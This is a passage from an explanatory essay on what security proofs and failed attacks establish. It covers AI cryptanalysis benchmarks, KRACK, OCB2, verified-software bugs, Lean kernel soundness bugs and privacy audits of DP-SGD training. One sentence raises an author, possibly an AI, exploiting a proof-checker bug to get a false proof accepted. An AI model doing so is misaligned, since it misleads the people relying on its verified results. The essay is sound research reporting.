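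Green was less sure about factoring, and argued in July that too few people have ever worked on these problems, including RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. Green was calm about symmetric ciphers at the time, comparing their design to driving a tractor into quicksand and burying it under cement. By October Green had become more pessimistic. *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes a "rather pessimistic" series of posts in which Green discussed AI vastly outperforming people at attacking both kinds of cipher. Schneier was more optimistic, trusting in cryptographers' tendency to over-engineer.

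Attacks on reduced versions of AES, the symmetric cipher used almost everywhere, show how over-engineered it is. AES scrambles data in 10 to 14 rounds, and cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer. Claude Mythos Preview improved a 2013 attack on seven rounds by a modest constant factor, but the attack still needs about 2⁸⁹ operations after the victim has encrypted 2¹⁰⁵ texts of the attacker's choosing. Aumasson suspects the more significant result is that the model found nothing stronger. Such failures are more informative than the bare fact that a cipher is unbroken, because they show how far attackers have got and how slowly they are advancing. They don't guarantee that a new idea won't break the cipher. SIKE's prize challenges were supposed to give similar early warning, but they were broken in the same week as the full scheme.

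*Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes CryptanalysisBench, which tests how well AI models attack ciphers. Its creators also propose using it to stress-test new schemes before deployment. The benchmark could make failed attacks easier to interpret, because its weak schemes could serve as positive controls and give each model a measured miss rate for similar schemes. The SIKE reviewers never had such a measurement.

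Goldwasser welcomes the new attackers for this reason (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, wants confidence to rest on a system's ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny and to change in response to discoveries, "not on the absence of attacks". She is asking for null results that come from a real search, and by asking that systems be able to change, she concedes that some of those results will be wrong.

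CIRG makes the same concession in its practical advice. It recommends the highest security level that each application can support, systems whose algorithms can be replaced quickly, and hybrids that encrypt with two schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. A hybrid is at least as strong as the stronger scheme if engineers combine the two correctly. However, as with Butler and Finelli's redundant software, the two schemes may not fail independently, because a model that becomes much better at algebra could get better at attacking both.

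## Wi-Fi and verified software: attacks that succeeded despite a proof

SIKE was broken because the problem its proof assumed to be hard turned out to be easy. WPA2, which protected practically every secured Wi-Fi network in 2017, was broken that year although nobody had solved a hard problem or found a mistake in its proofs.

### What the Wi-Fi proofs left out

When a laptop joins a protected network, it and the access point already share a secret, usually derived from the password. They use a four-message exchange, the four-way handshake, to agree on a fresh key for the session:

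1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The laptop replies with a random number of its own. Both sides can now compute the session key from the shared secret and the two numbers.
3. The access point confirms, and the laptop installs the key, meaning that it starts encrypting with it.
4. The laptop acknowledges.

The laptop encrypts each packet by flipping its bits according to a stream computed from the session key and a packet counter. As with a one-time pad, this is safe only if the laptop never uses the same stream twice. The counter goes up with every packet, so each packet normally gets a new stream.

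Radio messages get lost, however, so an access point that receives no acknowledgement sends message 3 again. The laptop then reinstalls the same key and resets the counter, and its next packets reuse streams from earlier ones. An attacker who can guess the content of one packet can work out its stream and decrypt the other packet that used it. Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens named this KRACK, for key reinstallation attack. The attacker has to be within radio range and block the acknowledgement, although interference can cause the same fault by accident. The fault was worse on Android 6 and many Linux machines, because their Wi-Fi software wiped the key from memory after the first installation, apparently because of a remark in the Wi-Fi standard, and installed an all-zero key the second time.

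The handshake had a published proof. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) analysed the protocol in a formal logic and proved each part separately. Matthew Green explains in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that, under various assumptions, the handshake produces a strong secret key even if an attacker tampers with and replays messages. So the threat model already included the kind of interference that KRACK uses. KRACK doesn't reveal the session key or let the attacker pose as either side during the handshake, so the theorem is still true. But the proof did not model key installation, so it could not express when or how often a device starts using a key.

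Green also points to proofs that the encryption modes are highly secure, provided that nonces (numbers meant for one use, here the packet counter) never repeat. The handshake proof showed that the key stays secret, but the encryption proofs assume both a secret key and a counter that never goes back. Nobody had proved that the handshake meets the second condition, and it can in fact set the counter back.

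Failed attacks had not revealed the problem either. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) lists reasons the handshake had looked secure, including the proofs and the lack of attacks in over a decade, apart from password guessing. That record was weaker evidence of security than it seemed. Vanhoef found the flaw while rereading familiar OpenBSD code to finish another paper, when he saw a call to the function that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. This took no new mathematics, so the lack of attacks probably means that few people had asked the question.

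The proof itself may have discouraged them. Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, a defence by a company that does verification, argues that proofs should discourage further work in the areas they clearly cover, and need not cause complacency if people present them properly. This is a sensible division of labour, but it requires everyone to know what a proof does and doesn't cover, and Green calls this one hard to understand. Galois also notes that He and Mitchell had found a problem in an early version of WPA2, which led to a better specification.

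The first repairs were incomplete. In *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) could still force devices to reinstall the key for group traffic by combining two types of message, and they called for formal modelling of the standard. Other researchers later built a model in which an attacker can exploit repeated nonces. KRACK works in this model when there are no countermeasures, but the researchers proved that the keys stay secret with some of the countermeasures Vanhoef and Piessens had suggested. Formal analysis could therefore find the attack once the model included the relevant behaviour.

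### OCB2: an error in the proof

OCB2's failure was more embarrassing. A cipher such as AES encrypts short blocks of fixed size, and a mode of operation is a method for applying it to longer messages. OCB2 is a fast mode that also detects tampering. It came with a security proof, and the standards body ISO adopted it in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) says that experts had studied it extensively and widely believed it secure because of its proofs.

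Inoue and Minematsu were rereading those proofs for educational purposes when they noticed a small gap. They trusted the design and tried to close the gap, but after several attempts they found a way to forge messages.

OCB2's proof relied on a security theorem about a component called XEX* in a case where the theorem's conditions did not hold. XEX* can process a block in two ways, and each use takes a label. The theorem holds only if nobody uses the same label in both ways. OCB2 processes the last block of a message differently from the others. If an attacker cuts an encrypted message short, a block from the middle becomes the last one, and the receiver processes it the other way under the label the sender already used.

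Within three weeks of the first report, other researchers had extended the forgery attack to recover complete messages. Inoue and colleagues (2019) combined the results, proposed repairs with new proofs, and reported that ISO was withdrawing OCB2. Their attacks did not apply to its successor, OCB3. But *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* describes a flaw in OCB3's proof as well, which relies on an implicit condition that can fail when the nonces are short. When it fails, a correct implementation can lose both secrecy and protection against forgery until the user changes the key.

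### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

People checked OCB2's proof by reading it and missed an error for about 14 years. In software verification, developers write a specification of what the program should do, and usually a proof-checking program, instead of a human reader, confirms every step of the argument that the code meets the specification.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three such programs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers and has to keep them consistent when machines crash and messages go missing. The team read the code, disturbed the network and the disk on purpose, and found 16 bugs. Grouped by the assumption that failed, they are:

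| Assumption | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Messages arrive complete, once and in the expected form | 5 | A duplicated packet made a Chapar server overwrite newer data with an old update |
| Disk operations finish and report errors clearly | 3 | Verdi discarded its old snapshot before the new one was safe, so a crash in between lost data |
| Memory and packet sizes are never a problem | 3 | A server 500,000 requests behind made Verdi's lead server run out of stack memory |
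| The specification captures what users need | 2 | A check in a Chapar client tested a condition that was always true |
| The verification tools run and report failures | 3 | IronFleet's build tool approved any program at all if the prover crashed |

Eleven of the bugs, those in the first three rows, belong to what the team calls the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and the operating system. Nine of them could crash or hang a server. The out-of-memory crash is an awkward case because it happened inside a function generated from verified code, although the proof did not cover memory use.

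The other specification bug, in IronFleet, was disputed. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program so that it no longer filtered out duplicate requests, and it still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and did not consider filtering duplicates part of the consistency property. An application that expected the filtering could still give wrong results.

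The team spent more than eight months searching and looked specifically for bugs in the distributed protocols, the hardest part to get right, but none of the 16 bugs it found was there. In a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, 12 of 555 bugs were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The team warns against comparing totals, since the verified programs were research prototypes and the unverified systems were large products with many users. Those users also reported the 12 protocol bugs, so we don't know how many the team would have found with its own methods. Still, it found many bugs next to the verified code, so its failure to find any in the protocols is decent evidence that verification prevented them.

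In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objected that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques, to find out which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The study can't show which one does. It also can't show how often verified software fails in use, because a count of 16 bugs in three prototypes doesn't give a failure rate.

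### What random testing found in CompCert

Compilers provide a better comparison because the same tool tested verified and unverified ones. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes the experiments behind the CompCert result. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs, each with exactly one correct meaning. The testers compile each program with several compilers, run the compiled versions and compare their output. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and a majority vote suggests which. The testers therefore don't need to know the correct output in advance.

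All eleven compilers, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others wrongly. The commercial ones did both within a few hours of testing. Csmith found 49 bugs in GCC and 75 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers, in the middle stages where compilers optimise code.

One of the six bugs in CompCert's unverified front end made −1 compare as greater than a value that can only be 0 or 1. Two other bugs occurred because the formal model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The assembler, which runs after CompCert, rejected the numbers that were too large, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would. After the reports, the main developer extended the proof to cover some of the trickier parts of the front end.

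Csmith found no wrong translations in CompCert's verified middle stages, but it did find a handful of crashes, and it found more later. In a comment on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, somebody who evidently worked on CompCert writes that, after the compiler gained 64-bit integers, Csmith exposed "nasty missing cases" in which the back end stopped with an internal error. These crashes don't contradict the theorem, because a compiler that stops has not translated anything wrongly. Csmith's programs also contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the six CPU-years of failed searching are little evidence of how CompCert handles those.

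### Machine-checked programs in 2026

A weekend experiment in 2026 gave a similar result. The developers of lean-zip, a file compression program, had proved in the proof language Lean that decompressing the compressed data returns the original for any input under a gigabyte. A researcher set a Claude agent to attack the program with standard bug-finding tools. In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It found a way to make the program stop working, in a part with no specification, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The memory error affected every version of Lean up to then. When bumbledraven (2026) posted *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* to the forum Hacker News, a commenter objected to the title because neither bug was in anything covered by the proof. The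 objection is correct, though the distinction may not matter to a user whose program crashes.

A proof can also cover the right code in too few situations. *Pre-QED* (2026) gives the example of a small library that opens, reads and closes a file. The read function limits each request to the total size of the file instead of the amount still unread. The two are the same for the first read. Developers often test such a library through a harness, a short program that calls its functions, and the one in this example reads only once. A machine-checked proof that the harness never crashes on any input up to 64 MB is therefore correct, but a program that reads twice can read past the end of the data.

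Verification also finds bugs before any proof exists. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports a bug in SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, found during an attempt to prove the code correct. A hash function wrote some of its output to the wrong place when a program asked for the output in several pieces, as ML-KEM and ML-DSA do. The SymCrypt team independently found the same bug through testing that compared the outputs of different implementations.

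Testing did better still in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes a large effort to prove parts of that library free of such errors. The effort found wrong documentation, missing safety annotations and some incorrect results, but no previously unknown memory vulnerability. The paper treats this as evidence that the existing tests were effective. That seems right, because a function with a memory error within the proof's scope can't be proved memory-safe, so each finished proof shows that the tests had not missed such an error there. Few other test programmes have been checked so strictly for missed errors.

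### Four ways a guarantee fails

These failures came from an error in the proof, a wrong specification, an unsound assumption or an unverified component, and some came from more than one.

OCB2 and OCB3 had errors in their proofs. Machine checking removes nearly all such errors, because a checker accepts the use of a theorem only after somebody has shown that its conditions hold. But the checker itself can be wrong. In July 2026, somebody published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel, the small core that checks every proof, accepted it, and so did a separately written checker, Nanoda. Three days later a researcher traced the false proof to a bug in the kernel. A second checker is supposed to guard against such bugs, but as with Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, separate authorship did not make the failures independent. In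 September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean 4.33.1 apparently approving a bogus proof of that theorem, because of a bug in all stable versions up to that one. An honest author is unlikely to hit such a bug by accident, but the risk is greater when the author, human or AI, gains from getting a false proof accepted.

A specification is wrong when it omits something that users need, such as IronFleet's filtering of duplicates or the second read in *Pre-QED*'s library. Machine checking doesn't remove this problem, although writing a precise specification exposes some mistakes, as it did in Rust. Fonseca and colleagues suggest breaking the program on purpose and seeing whether verification still passes, as a positive control for the specification. They also recommend giving the tools programs that ought to fail, a simple test that would have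 exposed the fault in IronFleet's build tool.

An assumption is unsound when the real system does not satisfy it. Chapar's developers assumed that the network never loses or duplicates messages, but real networks can do both. Certificates for image classifiers can fail because they assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. Some privacy proofs have described a different algorithm from the one that ran. A proof checker does not test assumptions, so it can't detect these mismatches.

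CompCert's front end, Verdi's recovery code and Lean's runtime were unverified. Developers can extend a proof to cover such components, as CompCert's developers did, but some code around the verified part always remains unverified.

KRACK exploited an error in the handshake proof's specification, which did not require a device to install each key only once. The attack also made nonces repeat, which the encryption proofs had assumed would not happen. All of these proofs would still have passed a machine check.

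### A proof about a program and a machine that runs it

Critics of verification anticipated much of this. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading its proof, explaining it to each other and using it in other work. They thought nobody would do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull, so those proofs would never earn the same trust. James Fetzer made a more basic objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that a proof can establish what follows from the definition of an abstract machine, but a program runs on a physical machine, whose behavior can only be known by observation.

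Fetzer's point is correct, and row-hammer is a good example of it. It applies to every proof, so better proofs can't answer it, but it does not make proofs useless. Fonseca and colleagues argue that a verified component can violate its proved properties only if developers introduce both a bug in the code and a bug in the specification or verifier that hides it. In ordinary software, a bug in the code is enough. Their results fit this argument, since IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no shim-layer bugs.

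The 1979 argument has held up less well. Experts did read OCB2's proof and build on it, and the error survived for 14 years. Proof checkers have also shifted the need for human review from individual proofs to the checker. Few people will ever read the proofs about lean-zip, but many people use Lean and have reason to examine its kernel, which may be why the false Collatz proof lasted only three days. Lipton's own blog later covered the CompCert result in *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), under the heading "Formal Methods as Bugscreen".

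If proofs reduce the area where failures can occur, failed attacks on the rest become more informative. The specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools in Fonseca's study typically came to only a few hundred lines, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000, and a tester can search that much code thoroughly. The team's own toolkit tests only these parts and detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but the team built it after finding those bugs, so this isn't an elicitation rate for new ones. The study also left out operating systems, hardware and the cores of the verifiers, which is where the Lean kernel bug was, so the area that still needs testing is larger than a few hundred lines.

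## Private training of models: a proved limit on leakage and measured leaks

Machine learning models can memorise parts of their training data. If a hospital trains a model on patient records and publishes the model, an attacker may work out whether a particular person's record was used (membership inference) or even recover the record itself. Proofs about private training set a numerical limit on how much any attacker can learn, whereas proofs about software usually establish that some failure never happens. Attacks measure leakage on the same scale as the limit, so it is unusually easy to see when a proof and an attack disagree.

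### What differential privacy promises

Survey researchers have protected respondents with random noise since 1965. Suppose a survey asks whether people have ever taken illegal drugs. Each respondent secretly flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer yes or no according to the second flip. Three quarters of the answers are then true, and a "yes" is three times as likely from someone who has taken drugs as from someone who hasn't. A single answer is weak evidence about the person who gave it, but researchers can still estimate how common drug use is from thousands of answers.

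Differential privacy generalises this idea. In the definition that Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, use, a randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ only by the addition or removal of one person's data, and for any set S of possible outputs,

P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one person can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. In the survey, e^ε is 3, so ε is about 1.1. The allowance δ should be well below one over the number of records, because an algorithm that publishes one randomly chosen record in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ of about that size.

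The definition limits attackers directly. Let S be the set of trained models that lead an attacker to say "this person was in the data". If the person was in the data, the probability of landing in S is the attack's true positive rate. If not, it is the false positive rate. Therefore

true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ.

For ε = 4.38, e^ε is about 80, so an attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most about 8% of members. The table gives this limit for other values of ε, with δ close to zero. It also gives the attacker's best possible accuracy when a fair coin decides whether a person's record is included in the training data.

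| ε | Members identified at 0.1% false positives, at most | Correct guesses about a coin flip, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88% |
| 4.38 | 8% | 98.8% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 8 the theorem still holds, but it does not rule out an almost perfect attack. According to *Advancing Differential Privacy* (Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2024), many large deployments use parameters that give little if any meaningful privacy.

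This limit, unlike most limits on attackers, does not depend on their computing power. It holds even if the attacker knows every other record in the dataset. Nothing anyone later does with the model can weaken it, but repeated use of the same data does, because the leaks add up. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) gives the example of Apple's first deployment, which advertised an ε of 1 but allowed a total of 16 per day. After a few days, the accumulated ε was too large to guarantee much privacy.

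### Adding noise during training

Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent. For each record, the computer works out a gradient, a list of numbers describing how to change the model's parameters to reduce its error on that record. It averages the gradients over a batch of records, adjusts the parameters and repeats. DP-SGD, the standard private version, changes each round as follows:

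1. It puts each record in the batch independently with probability q.
2. It computes a gradient for each record in the batch and clips it, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a limit c to length c.
3. It adds the clipped gradients together and adds random noise to every coordinate, with a standard deviation of σ times c.
4. It updates the model with the noisy sum.

Clipping limits how far any one record can move the model, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size. Sampling helps because an attacker does not know which rounds used a given record. A composition theorem then adds up the leakage over all rounds. By one common measure, and for reasonably strong noise, the total is roughly the number of rounds times q²/σ². Doubling the number of rounds therefore doubles the leakage, and doubling the noise cuts it to a quarter.

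The noise also makes the model less accurate. Cyffers compares an accuracy of around 90% for the best ordinary models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 39.2% for a model trained entirely with differential privacy at ε = 8. Developers are therefore tempted to accept a large ε, or to use some other method that is claimed to protect privacy with a smaller loss of accuracy.

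### Measuring leakage from below

The proof gives a ceiling on ε. A privacy audit gives a floor: the evaluator attacks the algorithm and calculates the smallest ε that would allow the attack to do so well. Rearranging the inequality above, an attack shows that

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate).

Auditors have to allow for luck. An attack that identifies one member and produces no false positives has an observed false positive rate of zero, which would imply an infinite ε, but a couple more trials might change the result completely. Auditors therefore compute a confidence interval for each rate and calculate ε from the lowest plausible true positive rate and the highest plausible false positive rate. With the usual 95% confidence, a valid audit reports a lower bound above the true ε at most 5% of the time.

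Estimating the two rates used to require training hundreds or thousands of models, some with a chosen record and some without it. In 2023, Steinke and colleagues showed how to get a floor from a single training run. They select many test records, called canaries, and flip a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, they use the model to guess which canaries were included, and may abstain when unsure. If ε is 4 and δ is zero, at most 98.2% of their guesses should be right on average, so a significantly higher score would refute the claim. Their main theorem shows that many coin flips in one run can replace many separate runs, even though all the canaries influence the same model.

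One audit tested an image classifier trained with DP-SGD. The auditor could see every intermediate model and insert artificial gradients. For proved upper limits on leakage of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the audit found lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5, respectively. These numbers alone don't show whether the gaps arose because the proof was too cautious or because the audit was too weak.

An idealised test in the same paper distinguishes between the two explanations. The auditor sees 100,000 values, each a hidden coin flip coded as +1 or −1, plus random noise. The exact privacy level is known to be ε = 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. When the auditor guesses only the 1,510 clearest cases, 1,439 guesses are right, which gives a lower bound on ε of 2.675. No other number of guesses gives a higher bound. In terms of e^ε, the audit establishes a ratio of about 15, while the true ratio is 80. As a positive control,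 the test shows that this kind of audit can find a leak and still badly underestimate its size.

The shortfall has a statistical cause. More guesses reduce the effect of luck, but the extra guesses are less accurate. The theorem also has to allow for strange algorithms that rarely fail but expose many records at once when they do, which multiplies the effect of δ by hundreds. When the auditors tested a simpler kind of noise, which flips some of the answers, 10,000 guesses gave a floor of 3.87 for a true ε of 4.

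### Why a clean audit sets no ceiling

Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, worked out when one-run audits fail, even with the best possible choice of canaries and guesses. They describe three algorithms that have no finite ε at all when δ is zero, yet look almost perfectly private to such an audit:

- Name and Shame publishes one randomly chosen record. An auditor who has to guess about many records knows the answer for only one of them.
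- All or Nothing publishes the whole dataset with some small probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. If p is 1%, then 99 audits out of 100 see nothing.
- XOR publishes whether the number of ones in a list of bits is odd or even. Somebody who knows all the other bits can work out yours immediately, but an auditor who has chosen every bit at random learns nothing about any one of them.

The XOR problem matters most for DP-SGD, because each update sums over many records and mixes their effects. In a small experiment with a proved ε of 2, Keinan and colleagues got an average floor of 0.49 when each canary affected its own coordinate of the model. Putting eight canaries on each coordinate raised the floor to 0.62, because the gain from having more records to guess outweighed the extra mixing. They also propose an adaptive audit, where the auditor learns the right answer after each guess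 and uses it to make the next one. This gave higher floors than the ordinary method in a simplified one-step version of DP-SGD.

Audits that retrain the model many times don't have these weaknesses. With the right pair of datasets and enough runs, their floor approaches the true ε. But the auditor has to find that pair, and the guarantee covers every possible pair. A floor of zero is compatible with any ε, because it shows only that this attack, on these records, did no better than chance. For All or Nothing with p = 1%, a single run has an elicitation rate of 1%, and the auditor could not tell from a clean result that the rate was so low. Keinan and colleagues hope their analysis will stop people from using audits as a "fig leaf" for algorithms with poor guarantees.

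An audit can settle how much an algorithm leaks when the audit's lower bound matches the proof's upper bound. Steinke and colleagues cite work from 2021 that achieved this for DP-SGD by giving the attacker all the powers that the proof assumes. In that setting, the algorithm leaks as much as the theorem allows. If the attacker sees only the final model and can insert only real images, the audit's lower bounds are much smaller, and Steinke and colleagues say they can't tell whether such attackers learn less or whether better attacks have yet to be found.

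### Leaks above the proved limit

If the measured lower bound on leakage exceeds the proved upper bound, the proof, the code or the audit is wrong. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) found such a case in a new training method called backpropagation clipping. Its inventors reported 98.9% accuracy at recognising handwritten digits with an ε of 0.21, thirty times better than the previous state of the art.

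The auditors took a test image, gave it the wrong label and put a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models on the standard set of 60,000 digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus this one image. The attack classified the image as a member if the model's error on it was below a threshold. It did so correctly for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and wrongly for 174 of those trained without it. At an ε of 0.21, the true positive rate should have been at most about a quarter higher than the false positive rate, but it was 28 times as high. Even after a very cautious allowance for chance, ε had to be above 2.79.

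The cause was a mistake in the code. Training software usually averages errors over the batch, so each record's contribution is divided by the batch size before clipping. The programmers divided by the batch size again when they calculated how much noise to add, which made the noise too small by a factor of 4,096, the batch size. The inventors accepted the finding and began increasing the noise, which made the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two other projects with very similar mistakes.

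The auditors used far more computing than they needed. A thousand models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to refute the claimed ε with 99% confidence. A short attack would have exposed an error that a correct proof on paper could not reveal. The auditors picked the most promising of 25 images in a preliminary experiment, then discarded the models from that experiment to avoid biasing the result.

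Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* that a much more common analysis has a gap. The usual proof covers the noisy sum of gradients, but most real code then divides this sum by the expected or actual number of records in the batch, as the original DP-SGD paper did. An extra step like this is guaranteed to preserve privacy only if it doesn't use the private data again, and the number of records depends on whether a given person is included.

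Suppose the code divides by the expected batch size, and the dataset has either four records or five. The noise in the update is then 25% more spread out with four records than with five. An attacker who sees one coordinate of the update can't tell the difference, but a small neural network has more than 20,000 coordinates, enough to estimate the spread to within about half a percent. The attacker can then tell the two datasets apart from the noise alone. As a result, the guarantee that Wang and colleagues derive gets weaker as the model gets larger, whereas the usual guarantee doesn't depend on the model's size.

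They measured leakage above the claimed limit in the training steps of four published methods. They acknowledge that the settings were extreme. They audited single rounds of training, on datasets that shared two to five records, with parameters chosen to make a violation easy to see. They reimplemented three of the methods using a version of Opacus, Meta's library for private training, that matches the published descriptions. The released code for those three, which they did not run, used other versions. For full-sized datasets they have only theory, which proves a violation only when every round uses every record. In other cases they can prove only a weaker guarantee than the advertised one, which doesn't establish that more information leaks.

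The division reveals something about the number of records, which exposes a person only to an attacker who knows exactly how many other records there are. Differential privacy guarantees protection against such an attacker, so the violation is real, but a hospital might reasonably worry more about other attacks. With 60,000 records, adding or removing one changes the spread of the noise by less than 0.002%, so a single round reveals very little, although small leaks can add up over thousands of rounds. The problem also looks easy to fix. Wang and colleagues prove, for the version of the code that rounds the expected batch size down, that the usual guarantee holds whenever the divisor is the same with and without the person. Developers who fix the divisor in advance, without looking at the data, should therefore keep the original guarantee.

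Many earlier audits of DP-SGD had found no violation because, as Wang and colleagues explain, they tested versions that leave out the division. Steinke and colleagues, for example, print an algorithm that updates the model with the noisy sum itself. Those audits could not have detected this fault, however many models the auditors trained. But one group of researchers had already pointed out the problem with dividing by the expected batch size, and another had audited Opacus itself on small datasets and measured an ε of about 2.5, where the library reported about 1.2.

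A similar mismatch affects sampling. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that some programs shuffle the data and work through it in order but report the guarantee for independent random sampling. In each of these cases, the theorem was about a slightly different algorithm from the one that ran. Verified software has the same kind of gap between the model and the system.

### Defences without a proof

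Because noise greatly reduces a model's accuracy, researchers have looked for defences that have no guarantee but resist known attacks. InstaHide, a method from 2020, was supposed to let people share private images for training. It blends each image with several others and then flips the signs of randomly chosen pixel values. It won a Bell Labs Prize, and its inventors published 5,000 encoded images, made from 100 private ones, as a challenge.

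Carlini, Deng and colleagues recovered all 100 private images almost perfectly the same year, in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* (2020). They removed the sign flips by taking absolute values, then trained a neural network to recognise when two encodings contained the same private image, and used it to sort the encodings into groups. Each image appeared in about fifty encodings, so a group gave them enough noisy equations to solve for the original pixels. Blending in more images would have helped the attackers. They checked their results against the true images, which they had obtained by breaking the random number generator in InstaHide's code.

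The same paper also proves that no encoding can completely hide which of two datasets it came from if a model can still learn from the encoded data. This rules out protection as strong as encryption but not weaker protection, because the attacker's guaranteed advantage over guessing is only about one over the number of records, and differential privacy also permits some advantage. The attack, rather than this theorem, showed that InstaHide was insecure.

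InstaHide at least had a public challenge that it could fail, while many other defences rely on their inventors' own tests. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-examined five of these defences in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* and found that the usual tests understated their leakage about tenfold.

Part of the problem was that attack success was averaged over all records. On models with no defence, trained on a standard set of small images called CIFAR-10, a good attack identified 4% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 trained models to calculate the rate for each image, and for the most exposed image it was 99.9%. The images most at risk were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land. The 4% average hides records that leak almost every time, and in medical data the unusual records may well be the most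 sensitive. A developer can also improve the average without protecting anybody, by adding records that were never at risk.

Training 20,000 models for every test is impractical, so Aerni and colleagues inserted 500 canaries that imitate the most exposed records and trained only 64 models. Using the 500 most exposed images already in the dataset would have put the rate at only 63%, because exposure falls off quickly after the first few. Randomly mislabelled images came close to the true worst case for undefended models, but they would be useless for testing a defence that ignores labels, so the researchers chose different canaries for different defences.

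Weak attacks were another problem. One of the five defences, HAMP, replaces the model's confidence scores with random ones that keep the same order. This defeats attacks that use the scores, but earlier work had already shown that attackers can succeed using only the predicted label. Another defence trains the final model entirely on synthetic images. Aerni and colleagues knew of no previous membership inference tests of it, and some papers had argued that it was private by showing that the synthetic images didn't look like the real ones. The new evaluation used adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of each defence, as researchers on image classifiers had learned to do. None of the five defences effectively protected the most exposed records, and their ranking changed completely.

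Aerni and colleagues also compared the five defences with DP-SGD, tuned to reach similar accuracy. This required so little noise that the theorem no longer ruled out even total leakage. (At the highest accuracies, the proved ε can exceed 100 million.) DP-SGD still leaked less than any of the other defences, but the theorem can't explain its advantage in this test. The evidence for that advantage is a failed, or at least less successful, attack on one dataset, and the attackers do not claim that their methods were optimal. But the same evaluation found serious leaks in the five other defences, so it was clearly able to detect them.

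### Whether the limit is too pessimistic

That result supports a common complaint that differential privacy's proved limit on leakage can be far higher than what any real attacker could achieve. If so, developers who insist on a small ε sacrifice accuracy for protection they don't need.

Cyffers, who defends differential privacy, gives an example of how this can happen, in which the coin-flip survey has 3,790 possible answers, one for each emoji. With the same ε of about 1.1, the published answer would be wrong 99.92% of the time. To publish the true emoji three quarters of the time, as the yes-or-no survey does, ε would have to be 9.33. That guarantee would be worthless by the table above, yet anyone who sees the answer still has a one in four chance of being wrong about it. When there are many possible outputs, ε can be large because each wrong output is so unlikely, even though the attacker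 remains fairly uncertain. Cyffers cites evidence that attackers can't reconstruct training data as long as ε is small compared with the number of dimensions in the data.

The argument is stronger for reconstruction than for membership inference. Membership inference reveals only one bit, whether someone's record is in the dataset, but if the dataset comes from an HIV clinic, that bit may be what the patient wants to hide. The measured floors also limit how reassuring the argument is. For the classifier with a proved ε of 8, Steinke and colleagues measured a floor of 3.5. If 3.5 were the exact value, and a coin flip decided whether a record was included, an attacker could still guess the result correctly up to 97% of the time. However, their attacker had unrealistic powers, and the weaker audits did not settle how much an ordinary attacker could learn.

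Cummings and colleagues think audits can help developers choose ε, since the measured leakage may be much lower than the provable limit. But they warn that an audit gives only a lower bound on leakage, which doesn't guarantee a limit on the worst case.

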